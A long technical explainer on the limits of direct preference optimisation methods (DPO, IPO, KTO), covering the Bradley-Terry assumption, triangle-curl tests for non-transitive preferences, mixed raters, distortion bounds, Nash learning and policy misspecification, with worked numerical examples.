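# Limits of DPO, IPO and KTO: complex preferences, data quality and overoptimisation at high KL

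## What DPO, IPO and KTO train a model to do

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements of responses. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. DPO then adjusts the model so that the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was at the start. This happens late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method at the time. On a Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for RLHF. The largest models in those experiments had 6 billion parameters,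 so the scores are dated, but people still use and analyse the same loss function.

Two variants followed within a year. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization in *KTO*. All three are direct preference methods, which train on preference data with an ordinary supervised loss and no separate reward model. Many papers call them direct alignment algorithms.

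### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "winning") and a dispreferred response y_l. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the model to be trained generates both responses. In practice, people often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues used one such dataset themselves, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, which holds 170,000 dialogues. Each dialogue ends in two responses from an unidentified large language model and a label for the one a human preferred.

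A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. A short response might have a log-probability of −40. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

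To learn from pairs one needs some account of how the labels come about. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each response a single score, its reward r(x,y), and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores alone:

```
P(y1 beats y2) = σ( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) )      where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, and DPO relies on this.

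### The two-stage method

RLHF uses the pairs in two stages. It begins with a reward model, a second neural network that outputs a score for any prompt and response. Training this network means minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, which is ordinary binary classification: the loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the policy to maximise

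```
average of r(x,y) over the policy's own responses  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One estimates it by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over them. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model drifts away. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the responses varied. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

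RLHF takes a lot of memory and compute. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that RLHF has to load: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. RLHF also has to sample new responses throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it doesn't sample responses during training.

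### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix a prompt and suppose the reward r is known. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign gives something to minimise: the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over the policy's own responses. Now fold the reward into the reference model by defining a new distribution:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

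Z(x) = sum over all responses y of  π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )
```

Z(x) is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. It is the reference model with every response reweighted by exp(reward/β). If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.2 higher, the optimal policy makes it 7.4 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, but 1.5 times as likely at β = 0.5.

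Earlier papers already had this formula. It was hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards instead, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

```
r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

The awkward term now drops out. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it. What remains is the probability of the judge's choice, written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. Put the trainable policy π where π* stood, fit it by maximum likelihood, and the loss for one pair is

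```
L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ]  −  β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )
```

The quantity β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response, and the margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Training needs no separate reward model because the policy and the reference model together define the reward.

The gradient of this loss pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down, with a weight of β · σ(−margin). The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks once the margin is well above zero. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline without this weight, which maximises the winner's log-probability and minimises the loser's. On summarisation, it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

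### What the derivation assumes

The derivation of DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF share the same optimal policy even when preferences don't follow this model, provided that a best-fitting reward exists. The assumption is still needed for that shared policy to be correct, because without it both methods optimise a best fit to preferences that no set of scores describes. If every judge picks the same response in a pair, no finite best-fitting reward exists, because the fit keeps improving as the reward gap grows.

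The proof that π* is optimal also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, so an update that fits one preference pair also changes the probabilities of other responses, including responses to other prompts. In RLHF, a separate reward model can represent a reward that the policy cannot fully optimise, whereas DPO uses one network as both reward model and policy.

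The data, finally, have to cover the responses that matter. Azar and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, and a dataset that compares only y1 with y2. Their example concerns IPO, but the same reasoning applies to DPO because both losses depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the best ratio is 4 to 1. Then these policies all have exactly the same loss:

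- 80% on y1, 20% on y2, nothing on y3
- 40% on y1, 10% on y2, 50% on y3
- 4% on y1, 1% on y2, 95% on y3

A model could end up writing y3 nearly every time even though nobody ever judged y3. The KL penalty in the two-stage objective would discourage this because it averages over the responses the policy writes. The divergence is 0.16 for the policy that writes y3 50% of the time and 0.88 for the one that writes it 95% of the time. DPO has no such term. The only part of the penalty it keeps is the reference model's log-probability for each of the two stored responses. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed the regularisation that losses of this kind apply, which depends on the dataset's responses, and found that it generally differs from the intended KL penalty. The claimed equivalence of DPO and RLHF applies only to ideal optima.

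Rafailov and colleagues do formally require the reference model to give every response a probability above zero. That condition is easy to satisfy, and it does not help here because the reference model in the example already meets it.

### One pair in numbers

If the preferred response in a pair has a log-probability of −40 under the reference model and the dispreferred one has −38, the model starts out more likely to write the dispreferred response. After some training, the log-probabilities might be −38 and −41. The log-ratios (trained minus reference) are then +2 and −3, a gap of 5.

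At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted chance that a judge prefers the winner is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so every pair started with a margin of 0, a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69.

Changing β changes how the same movement counts:

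| β | Implicit rewards | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Gap that fits an 80% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.10 and −0.15 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.58 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | +0.2 and −0.3 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | +1.0 and −1.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 2.8 |

The last column gives the gap at which training on this pair would settle if 80% of judges preferred the same response. Setting σ(β · gap) to 0.8 yields a gap of 1.39/β. The example model's gap of 5 is above the target of 2.8 at β = 0.5 but far below the target of 28 at β = 0.05. A smaller β requires larger changes in probability to express the same preference, which is how β controls drift in DPO even though the loss has no explicit KL term. If all judges agree, the required gap is infinite at every β.

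Suppose training had instead moved the log-probabilities to −42 and −45, giving log-ratios of −2 and −7. The gap is still 5, so the margin, the prediction and the loss are unchanged, but the preferred response is now about a seventh as likely as it was before training. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, note more generally that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss for this pair does not depend on which ones.

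### IPO, SLiC and KTO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write the losses of the pairwise methods DPO, IPO and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) in a common form, g(m), where m is the implicit reward margin and g is a convex function. The last two columns below show each loss for the worked pair at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

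| Method | g(m) | Loss at m = 0.5 | Loss at m = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | −log σ(m) | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| IPO (squared) | (m − 1)² | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − m) | 0.50 | 0 |

At a margin of 0.5, all three losses push the margin up. At 2.5, DPO's loss is small but still falling, so training keeps raising the margin, but ever more slowly. The hinge loss is flat, so the pair no longer affects the model. IPO's loss is rising, so training pulls the margin back towards 1. Tang and colleagues attribute the strength of regularisation to the shape of g at large margins, and conclude that a β that works well for one loss may work poorly for another.

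Results reported for "SLiC" in two papers may come from different methods. The original method, proposed in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), applies its hinge to the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, without a reference model, and adds a term that rewards imitation of a good response. Liu and colleagues give that original loss. The version in the table uses the implicit reward margin instead and omits the imitation term.

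KTO trains on single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. Its loss compares each response's log-ratio with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference model.

Papers scale IPO's target differently, which matters when comparing their results. The original loss, which uses τ in place of β, moves the log-ratio gap towards 1/(2τ). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) keeps that form. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts β inside the square with a target of 1/2, which gives the same gap but multiplies the loss and its gradients by β². Tang and colleagues, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, use a target of 1, as in the table, which doubles the gap. With the setting at 0.1, the original target is a gap of 5 and theirs is 10. The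 worked pair has a gap of 5, so it is exactly on target under the original scaling and halfway there under theirs. Reproducing an original run with τ = 0.1 requires β = 0.2 in the version with a target of 1.

### Which assumption each failure breaks

Complicated preferences break the Bradley-Terry assumption. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per response can reproduce their choices. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model does not remove this error, because even an unrestricted score function has it. Nearly unanimous labels also cause trouble under this assumption, because the fitted reward gap grows towards infinity and β stops limiting drift. Azar and colleagues designed IPO for this case. Noisy or contradictory labels are a problem because the derivation treats every label as a draw from one Bradley-Terry distribution, which does not hold when judges make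 mistakes or come from mixed groups. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO partly ignores such data.

The assumption that the policy can take any form fails when the policy cannot represent the reward behind the labels. This can happen even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Poor coverage causes the largest group of failures. Badly chosen pairs leave the model unconstrained where it needs guidance. Preferred responses can lose probability because the loss constrains only the ratios between stored responses. Poor coverage also seems to cause overoptimisation, in which further training lowers response quality while the training objective still improves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. Win rates tended to rise and then fall as the KL divergence grew, and runs with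 large KL budgets peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. They attribute this to the under-constrained loss. Those models are small and old by now, but the mechanism does not depend on size. Stronger limits on drift and fresh responses sampled during training are both attempts to constrain the model where the stored pairs do not.

The derivation also assumes there are enough labels to determine the preferences. Iterative versions of DPO, which sample new responses between rounds and have a separate preference model judge them, generally beat training on a fixed dataset. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found in controlled experiments that the separate preference model is itself a key part of this advantage, and proved that learning preferences explicitly allows better control of estimation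 error than leaving them implicit in the policy.

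## Checking whether one score per response can describe the preferences

DPO represents a judge's preferences with one number per response, the implicit reward. This works only if the preferences have a particular structure, which someone with enough judgements of the same responses can test for before training.

### Score differences around three responses

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a judge prefers one response to another equal the difference between their scores. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)): 0 for 50%, 1.39 for 80%, 2.20 for 90%.) For any three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the differences cancel:

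```
[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0
```

Real win rates can violate this rule. If the observed log-odds around the triangle don't sum to zero, no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates.

A cycle is the clearest violation of the rule. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 4.16, but one score per response would require them to sum to zero. If the data contain each pair equally often, each response wins as often as it loses, so the best fit gives all three equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.69 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), which is 0.19 more than the 0.50 from predicting the true win rates. DPO trained to this optimum would leave the relative probabilities of the three responses the same as in the reference model, regardless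 of the number of labels.

Preferences can also break the rule without a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, all at 90%. The ranking is obvious, but the log-odds sum to 2.20, because Bradley-Terry would need A to beat C 98.8% of the time. The best fit compromises:

| Preferences | Observed win rates | Sum of log-odds | Best-fitting predictions | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
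| Cycle | A over B, B over C, C over A: all 80% | 4.16 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.193 |
| Ordering | A over B, B over C, A over C: all 90% | 2.20 | 84%, 84%, 96% | 0.024 |

For the ordering, the fitted scores rank the responses correctly but space them wrongly. At β = 0.1, a 90% win rate corresponds to a gap in log-ratios of 22, but DPO would push the gap between A and C to about 33 and the gap between A and B to only 16.

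*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies a much looser requirement than the Bradley-Terry condition that DPO needs. The reward only has to score the preferred response in each pair higher. Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences are transitive, so the ordering meets this requirement and the cycle does not.

When no scores fit, the result also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true win rates in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its frequency. In the 80% cycle, doubling the number of comparisons between A and B breaks the tie, even though the judges' preferences stay the same. The fit then predicts that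 A beats B 62% of the time and beats C 56% of the time, although judges prefer C to A 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to C's becomes about 11 times what it was under the reference model.

### Triangle-curl, and why a larger model doesn't help

Wills and colleagues turn the triangle rule into a measure of how far preferences are from Bradley-Terry. Write f*(y,y′) for the true log-odds that a judge prefers y to y′. Their triangle-curl draws three responses independently from the distribution behind the comparisons, adds the log-odds around the triangle, and averages the square:

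```
curl(y1,y2,y3) = f*(y1,y2) + f*(y2,y3) + f*(y3,y1)

I(f*) = average of curl(y1,y2,y3)²  over prompts and triples of responses
```

I(f*) is provably zero if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, apart from cases of probability zero. The result does not cover pairs where everyone prefers the same response, because their log-odds are infinite.

They then bound the excess logistic loss of the best available score function s:

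```
excess loss  ≤  (1/8) · average of [ (s(y) − s(y′)) − (s*(y) − s*(y′)) ]²  +  (1/24) · I(f*)

excess loss  ≥  (δ²/6) · I(f*)
```

Here s* gives each response its average log-odds of beating a random opponent, which is the best approximation to f* in squared error that scores can provide. The first term of the upper bound measures how well the model can reproduce s*, and a large enough network can make it arbitrarily small. The second term does not depend on the model. The lower bound holds when all true and predicted win rates lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ, in which case any nonzero curl leaves a loss that no network can remove.

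The 80% cycle shows how tight these bounds are. Three independent draws give three different responses 2/9 of the time, and the squared sum is then 17.3, so the triangle-curl is 3.84. With δ just under 0.2, the bounds put the excess loss between 0.026 and 0.16 nats. The actual value is 0.13. (It is lower than the 0.19 in the table because a third of independently drawn pairs contain the same response twice and cost nothing.)

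A higher loss doesn't always mean worse decisions. Wills and colleagues also define contextual preference accuracy, the share of judgements in which the trained policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, with half credit for no change. In the 90% ordering, the best fit reaches the maximum of 90% despite its wrong spacing. In the cycle, the best fit leaves the relative probabilities unchanged and gets 50%. A policy that favoured A over B over C would get 60%, so minimising the loss doesn't find the most accurate scores here.

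*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss differently, according to which responses the model can distinguish. A reward model computes a response's score from its internal features, so responses with identical features must get identical scores. The information lost this way is the embedding loss. The remainder is the agreement cost, which is the loss from using one score per response to describe the preferences still visible in the features. In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with a win rate of 2/3. The excess loss is 0.057 nats per pair of different responses, all of it embedding loss if the features don't distinguish two of the responses and all of it agreement cost if they distinguish all three.

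Dong and colleagues extend the split to DPO and test it on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the features became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that richer representations can hurt. However, a model with richer features can always ignore the extra detail and reproduce a coarser model's scores, so the best attainable total cannot rise unless something else limits the scores. Any rise they measured must therefore come from the fitting or from some restriction on the scores. Their results do support the narrower point that more detailed features expose disagreements that scores can't represent.

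### Testing a dataset

Many preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, have only two responses per prompt, so they contain no triangles and unrestricted scores can fit them perfectly. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl to future work and report no value for any real dataset, so it remains unknown how badly ordinary chat preferences break the rule.

To check this for a particular task, one can generate three responses to each of a sample of prompts and have many judges compare all three pairs. With 50 independent judgements per pair and win rates near 90%, the standard error of the summed log-odds is about 0.8, so one could distinguish the sum of 2.20 in the ordering from zero, but not a sum of 1. Squaring a noisy sum also inflates the curl, so one has to subtract the sampling variance. A single judgement per pair is close to useless, because even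 judges who chose at random would produce a cycle in only a quarter of all triangles.

Pukdee and colleagues offer a check based on how the pairs were made. If the winner and the loser for each prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, the preferences always fit the Bradley-Terry model. The correct score for a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the winner's distribution to its probability under the loser's. Sampling winners from a strong model and losers separately from a weak one meets this condition, but editing each loser to produce its winner doesn't, because the two texts then depend on each other. Pukdee and colleagues treat such editing as a warning sign that the preferences may not fit the model.

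They also tested how the misfit changes with more data, using two sets of preferences over 16 synthetic items. One set follows Bradley-Terry and the other doesn't, but both have the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley-Terry set. On the other set it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores were converging on the best-fitting ones. When preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, more labels improve the scores but don't make one score per response an adequate description.

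### What a fit recovers from mixed raters

Disagreement between raters can easily produce these patterns. Suppose three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, but together they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox from social choice theory.

Pooling raters can also violate Bradley-Terry without creating a cycle. Suppose half the raters follow the model with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half choose at random, which also fits the model, with equal scores. Pooled, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under Bradley-Terry, A should then beat C 83% of the time, but the pooled figure is 74%.

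*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but that the model doesn't receive as input. Examples are the rater's identity and the instruction given to the rater. The Helpful and Harmless data combine comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a model trained on the combined set isn't told which is which.

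When every pair is equally likely to appear, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This is because, at the optimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the average win rates. The same argument works when both responses in each pair are drawn independently from any single distribution, with the averages taken over that distribution.

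Ranking by average win rate makes the winner depend on which other responses are in the data, and it can put a response above one that most judges prefer. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and beats C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A wins both of its contests, but B has the higher average because it beats C by more. The fitted scores put B ahead of A by 0.44, whereas A would be ahead if C were not in the data. At β = 0.1, DPO would make B about 80 times as likely relative to A as before, although most judges prefer A.

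It also ignores how much each rater cares. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of users value an answer without the grant at 0.6 and one with it at 0.5, while the other 20% value them at 0 and 1. The answer with the grant has the higher average value, 0.60 against 0.48, but 80% of labels go against it. A triangle test can't detect this problem because there are only two responses, and Bradley-Terry fits their labels perfectly.

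*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large the loss of average value can get. In the paper's setup, each rater has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A sharpness setting, written b here to distinguish it from DPO's β, controls how reliably raters choose the response they value more. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users can end up with half the average utility that was possible.

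Some distortion is unavoidable. With one comparison per rater, every method has a distortion of at least (b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)). At b = 5, a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and the bound is 2.5. For large b it is close to b/2. DPO and RLHF, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse:

| Setting | DPO and RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
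| No limit on drift from the reference model | at least about b, at most of order b² | about b/2 |
| Limited KL divergence, independently drawn pairs | grows at least exponentially in b | about b/2 |
| Limited KL divergence, correlated pairs | no finite bound in terms of b | about b/2 |

The last row is another reason for caution about pairs made by editing, since the two responses in each pair are correlated. The table's results are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy. They don't predict the loss on a typical dataset, but they show that DPO's objective doesn't rule out a very large loss.

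### Whether IPO avoids the problem

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to work without the Bradley-Terry assumption, and in one sense it does. IPO maximises the average probability that the policy's response beats a response from the data distribution, minus τ times the KL penalty. This objective makes sense for any preferences, including cyclic ones, and its optimal policy is

```
π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( average win rate of y / τ )
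```

But the average win rate is still a single number per response. In the 80% cycle, every response has an average win rate of 50%, so IPO stays at the reference model, as DPO does. In the example with the weak response C, IPO also favours B over A. More generally, if the pairs are independent draws from one distribution and a finite Bradley-Terry fit exists, DPO and IPO rank responses the same way by their change in probability relative to the reference model, because both follow average win rates. They differ in how far apart they push the responses, which matters most when labels are nearly unanimous. KTO also gives each response one implicit reward, although it treats contradictory labels differently.

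Azar and colleagues report an experiment that seems to contradict this. They built a table of preferences over four actions in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, while y4 beats all the others. The last two columns below are calculated from their table, assuming all pairs are equally frequent.

| | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | against y4 | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry score |
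|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | −0.02 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | −0.54 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.27 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 0.83 |

They report that, with a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1, IPO picks y4 and DPO picks y1. They attribute DPO's choice to y1's 99% win rate over y2, which "heavily skews the preference in y1's favour".

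IPO puts 78% of the probability on y4, as the formula predicts. The DPO result does not match a Bradley-Terry fit, which scores y4 0.85 higher than y1 and, at τ = 0.1, should make y4 several thousand times as likely. Azar and colleagues' own proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy also implies that DPO should favour y4, because RLHF starts from such a fit.

The paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Unequal sampling could produce it, but only if the data contained the pair y1 and y2 about 22 times as often as every other pair. A small sample could also produce it, since its win rates might differ considerably from those in the table, but the paper doesn't report how many comparisons were drawn for this example. The paper's explanation would make sense if DPO ranked actions by average log-odds, which give extreme win rates more weight. Even by that measure, y4 leads y1 by 0.82 to 0.60,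 and y1 would overtake it only if y1 beat y2 more than 99.6% of the time. Until someone reproduces the result, it is poor evidence that IPO handles non-transitive preferences better than DPO.

### Modelling pairs directly

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't reduce each response to a single score. It can be almost as simple as a reward model. One construction gives each response two numbers, (a, b), and sets the log-odds of y1 over y2 to a1·b2 − b1·a2. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.27 reproduce the 80% cycle.

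Such a model no longer identifies a best response, because how well a response does depends on which response it is compared with. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to have its responses preferred to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In Gölz and colleagues' definition, both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. The resulting policy wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within that limit.

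In the 80% cycle, suppose the reference model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. DPO and IPO leave these probabilities unchanged, and a policy that always writes C would beat the resulting policy 71% of the time. Without a KL limit, the Nash solution writes each response a third of the time, and no policy beats it more than half the time. In the example with the weak response C, the Nash solution is A, which beats both other responses. In the four-action table, it is y4, which IPO also chooses.

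IPO can become a Nash method if the data change during training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues) describes a result by Calandriello and colleagues that minimising the IPO loss on responses sampled from the current policy amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. The loss function stays the same, but the policy's opponent is now the policy itself instead of a fixed dataset.

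The main evidence for Nash learning here is its distortion bound of b/2, which is the best any method can guarantee and holds for any KL limit and any way of drawing the pairs. This is a theoretical advantage in the worst case, and it doesn't show that a language model trained this way writes better responses. The practical drawbacks are clearer. Nash training needs fresh responses from the policy and a judge to compare them, so it gives up the main convenience of DPO. A judge that has to read both responses together needs 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair among 100 responses, while a reward model needs 100 scores. When preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium is a mixture of responses, so two users with the same prompt may get different answers by design.

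Nash learning still produces one policy for everybody. If the disagreement comes from distinct groups of raters, one alternative is to preserve it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a preference model to output a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution signals that the preferences depend on hidden context, meaning information the model isn't given. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, penalising responses with wide distributions made the model much less likely to prefer jailbroken answers, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request it should refuse.

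Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, train a set of policies without labels for which group each rater belongs to. Their method starts with a pool of candidate models and puts the recorded preferences in random order. It keeps the candidates that rank the first preference correctly, then those that also rank the second correctly, and so on until one remains, skipping any preference that no remaining candidate satisfies. Repeating this with new random orders selects candidates that satisfy different, incompatible sets of preferences. The method then adds small random changes to the selected models and starts again. They prove that, if the labels contain no noise, the best policy for each group is among those that such a selection should preserve. The method requires training a population of models and a way to decide,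 at use time, which one each person should get.

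## Checking whether the model can represent what the preferences ask for

Even when one score per response describes the preferences perfectly, DPO may not find the best policy. The policy has to represent those scores through its own probabilities, and a real network can't set the probability of every response separately. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different 100-token responses, but a model might have only 8 billion parameters to adjust. If the policy can't represent the true rewards, it is misspecified, and more labels don't remove the resulting error.

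### DPO as a weighted projection

Every policy defines an implicit reward for each response, so the policies that a network can represent define a set of expressible reward functions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks the member of this set that minimises

```
sum over pairs (y, y′) of   n(y,y′) · KL( P*(y beats y′) ‖ P_π(y beats y′) )
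```

Here n(y,y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses, P* is the true win rate, and P_π is the win rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict. The result follows because, with unlimited labels, the DPO loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus a term for the randomness of the judges' choices, which doesn't depend on the policy. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the expressible set.

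If the true reward belongs to the set, every term can reach zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and the counts determine which pairs the model fits better. The same weighting applies to preferences that no score can describe, but here suitable scores exist and the network can't represent them.

To test whether the policy can express the rewards, one can train two models on the same pairs but repeat some types of pair more often in one run. If the policy can express the rewards and there are plenty of labels, the two models should be nearly the same. A large difference may mean that it can't, although scarce labels, early stopping or preferences that violate Bradley-Terry can also cause one.

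### A three-response example

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly the projection can go wrong with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ:

```
π_θ  ∝  [ e^θ,  e^(−θ),  1 ]
```

The reference model has θ = 0, so it produces each response with probability 1/3 and has an expected reward of 1. Response 3's probability always lies between the other two, so no value of θ can rank the responses in the correct order, 2, 1, 3. A negative θ still makes the best response the most likely.

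The normalising term cancels when one subtracts two implicit rewards, which leaves

```
reward(1) − reward(3)  =    βθ      (true value 1)
reward(2) − reward(3)  =   −βθ      (true value 2)
reward(2) − reward(1)  =  −2βθ      (true value 1)
```

Suppose β = 1 and almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The labels correctly favour response 1, and DPO fits them by moving θ to 1. But raising θ also lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three, from 33% to 9%, so the expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.85.

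With equal counts, the two pairs that include response 2 outweigh the third. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σ(θ) + σ(2θ) = 0.694, so θ is about −0.43, and the expected reward rises to about 1.17.

| Training, at β = 1 | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |
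| DPO, 50 comparisons of 1 and 3, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
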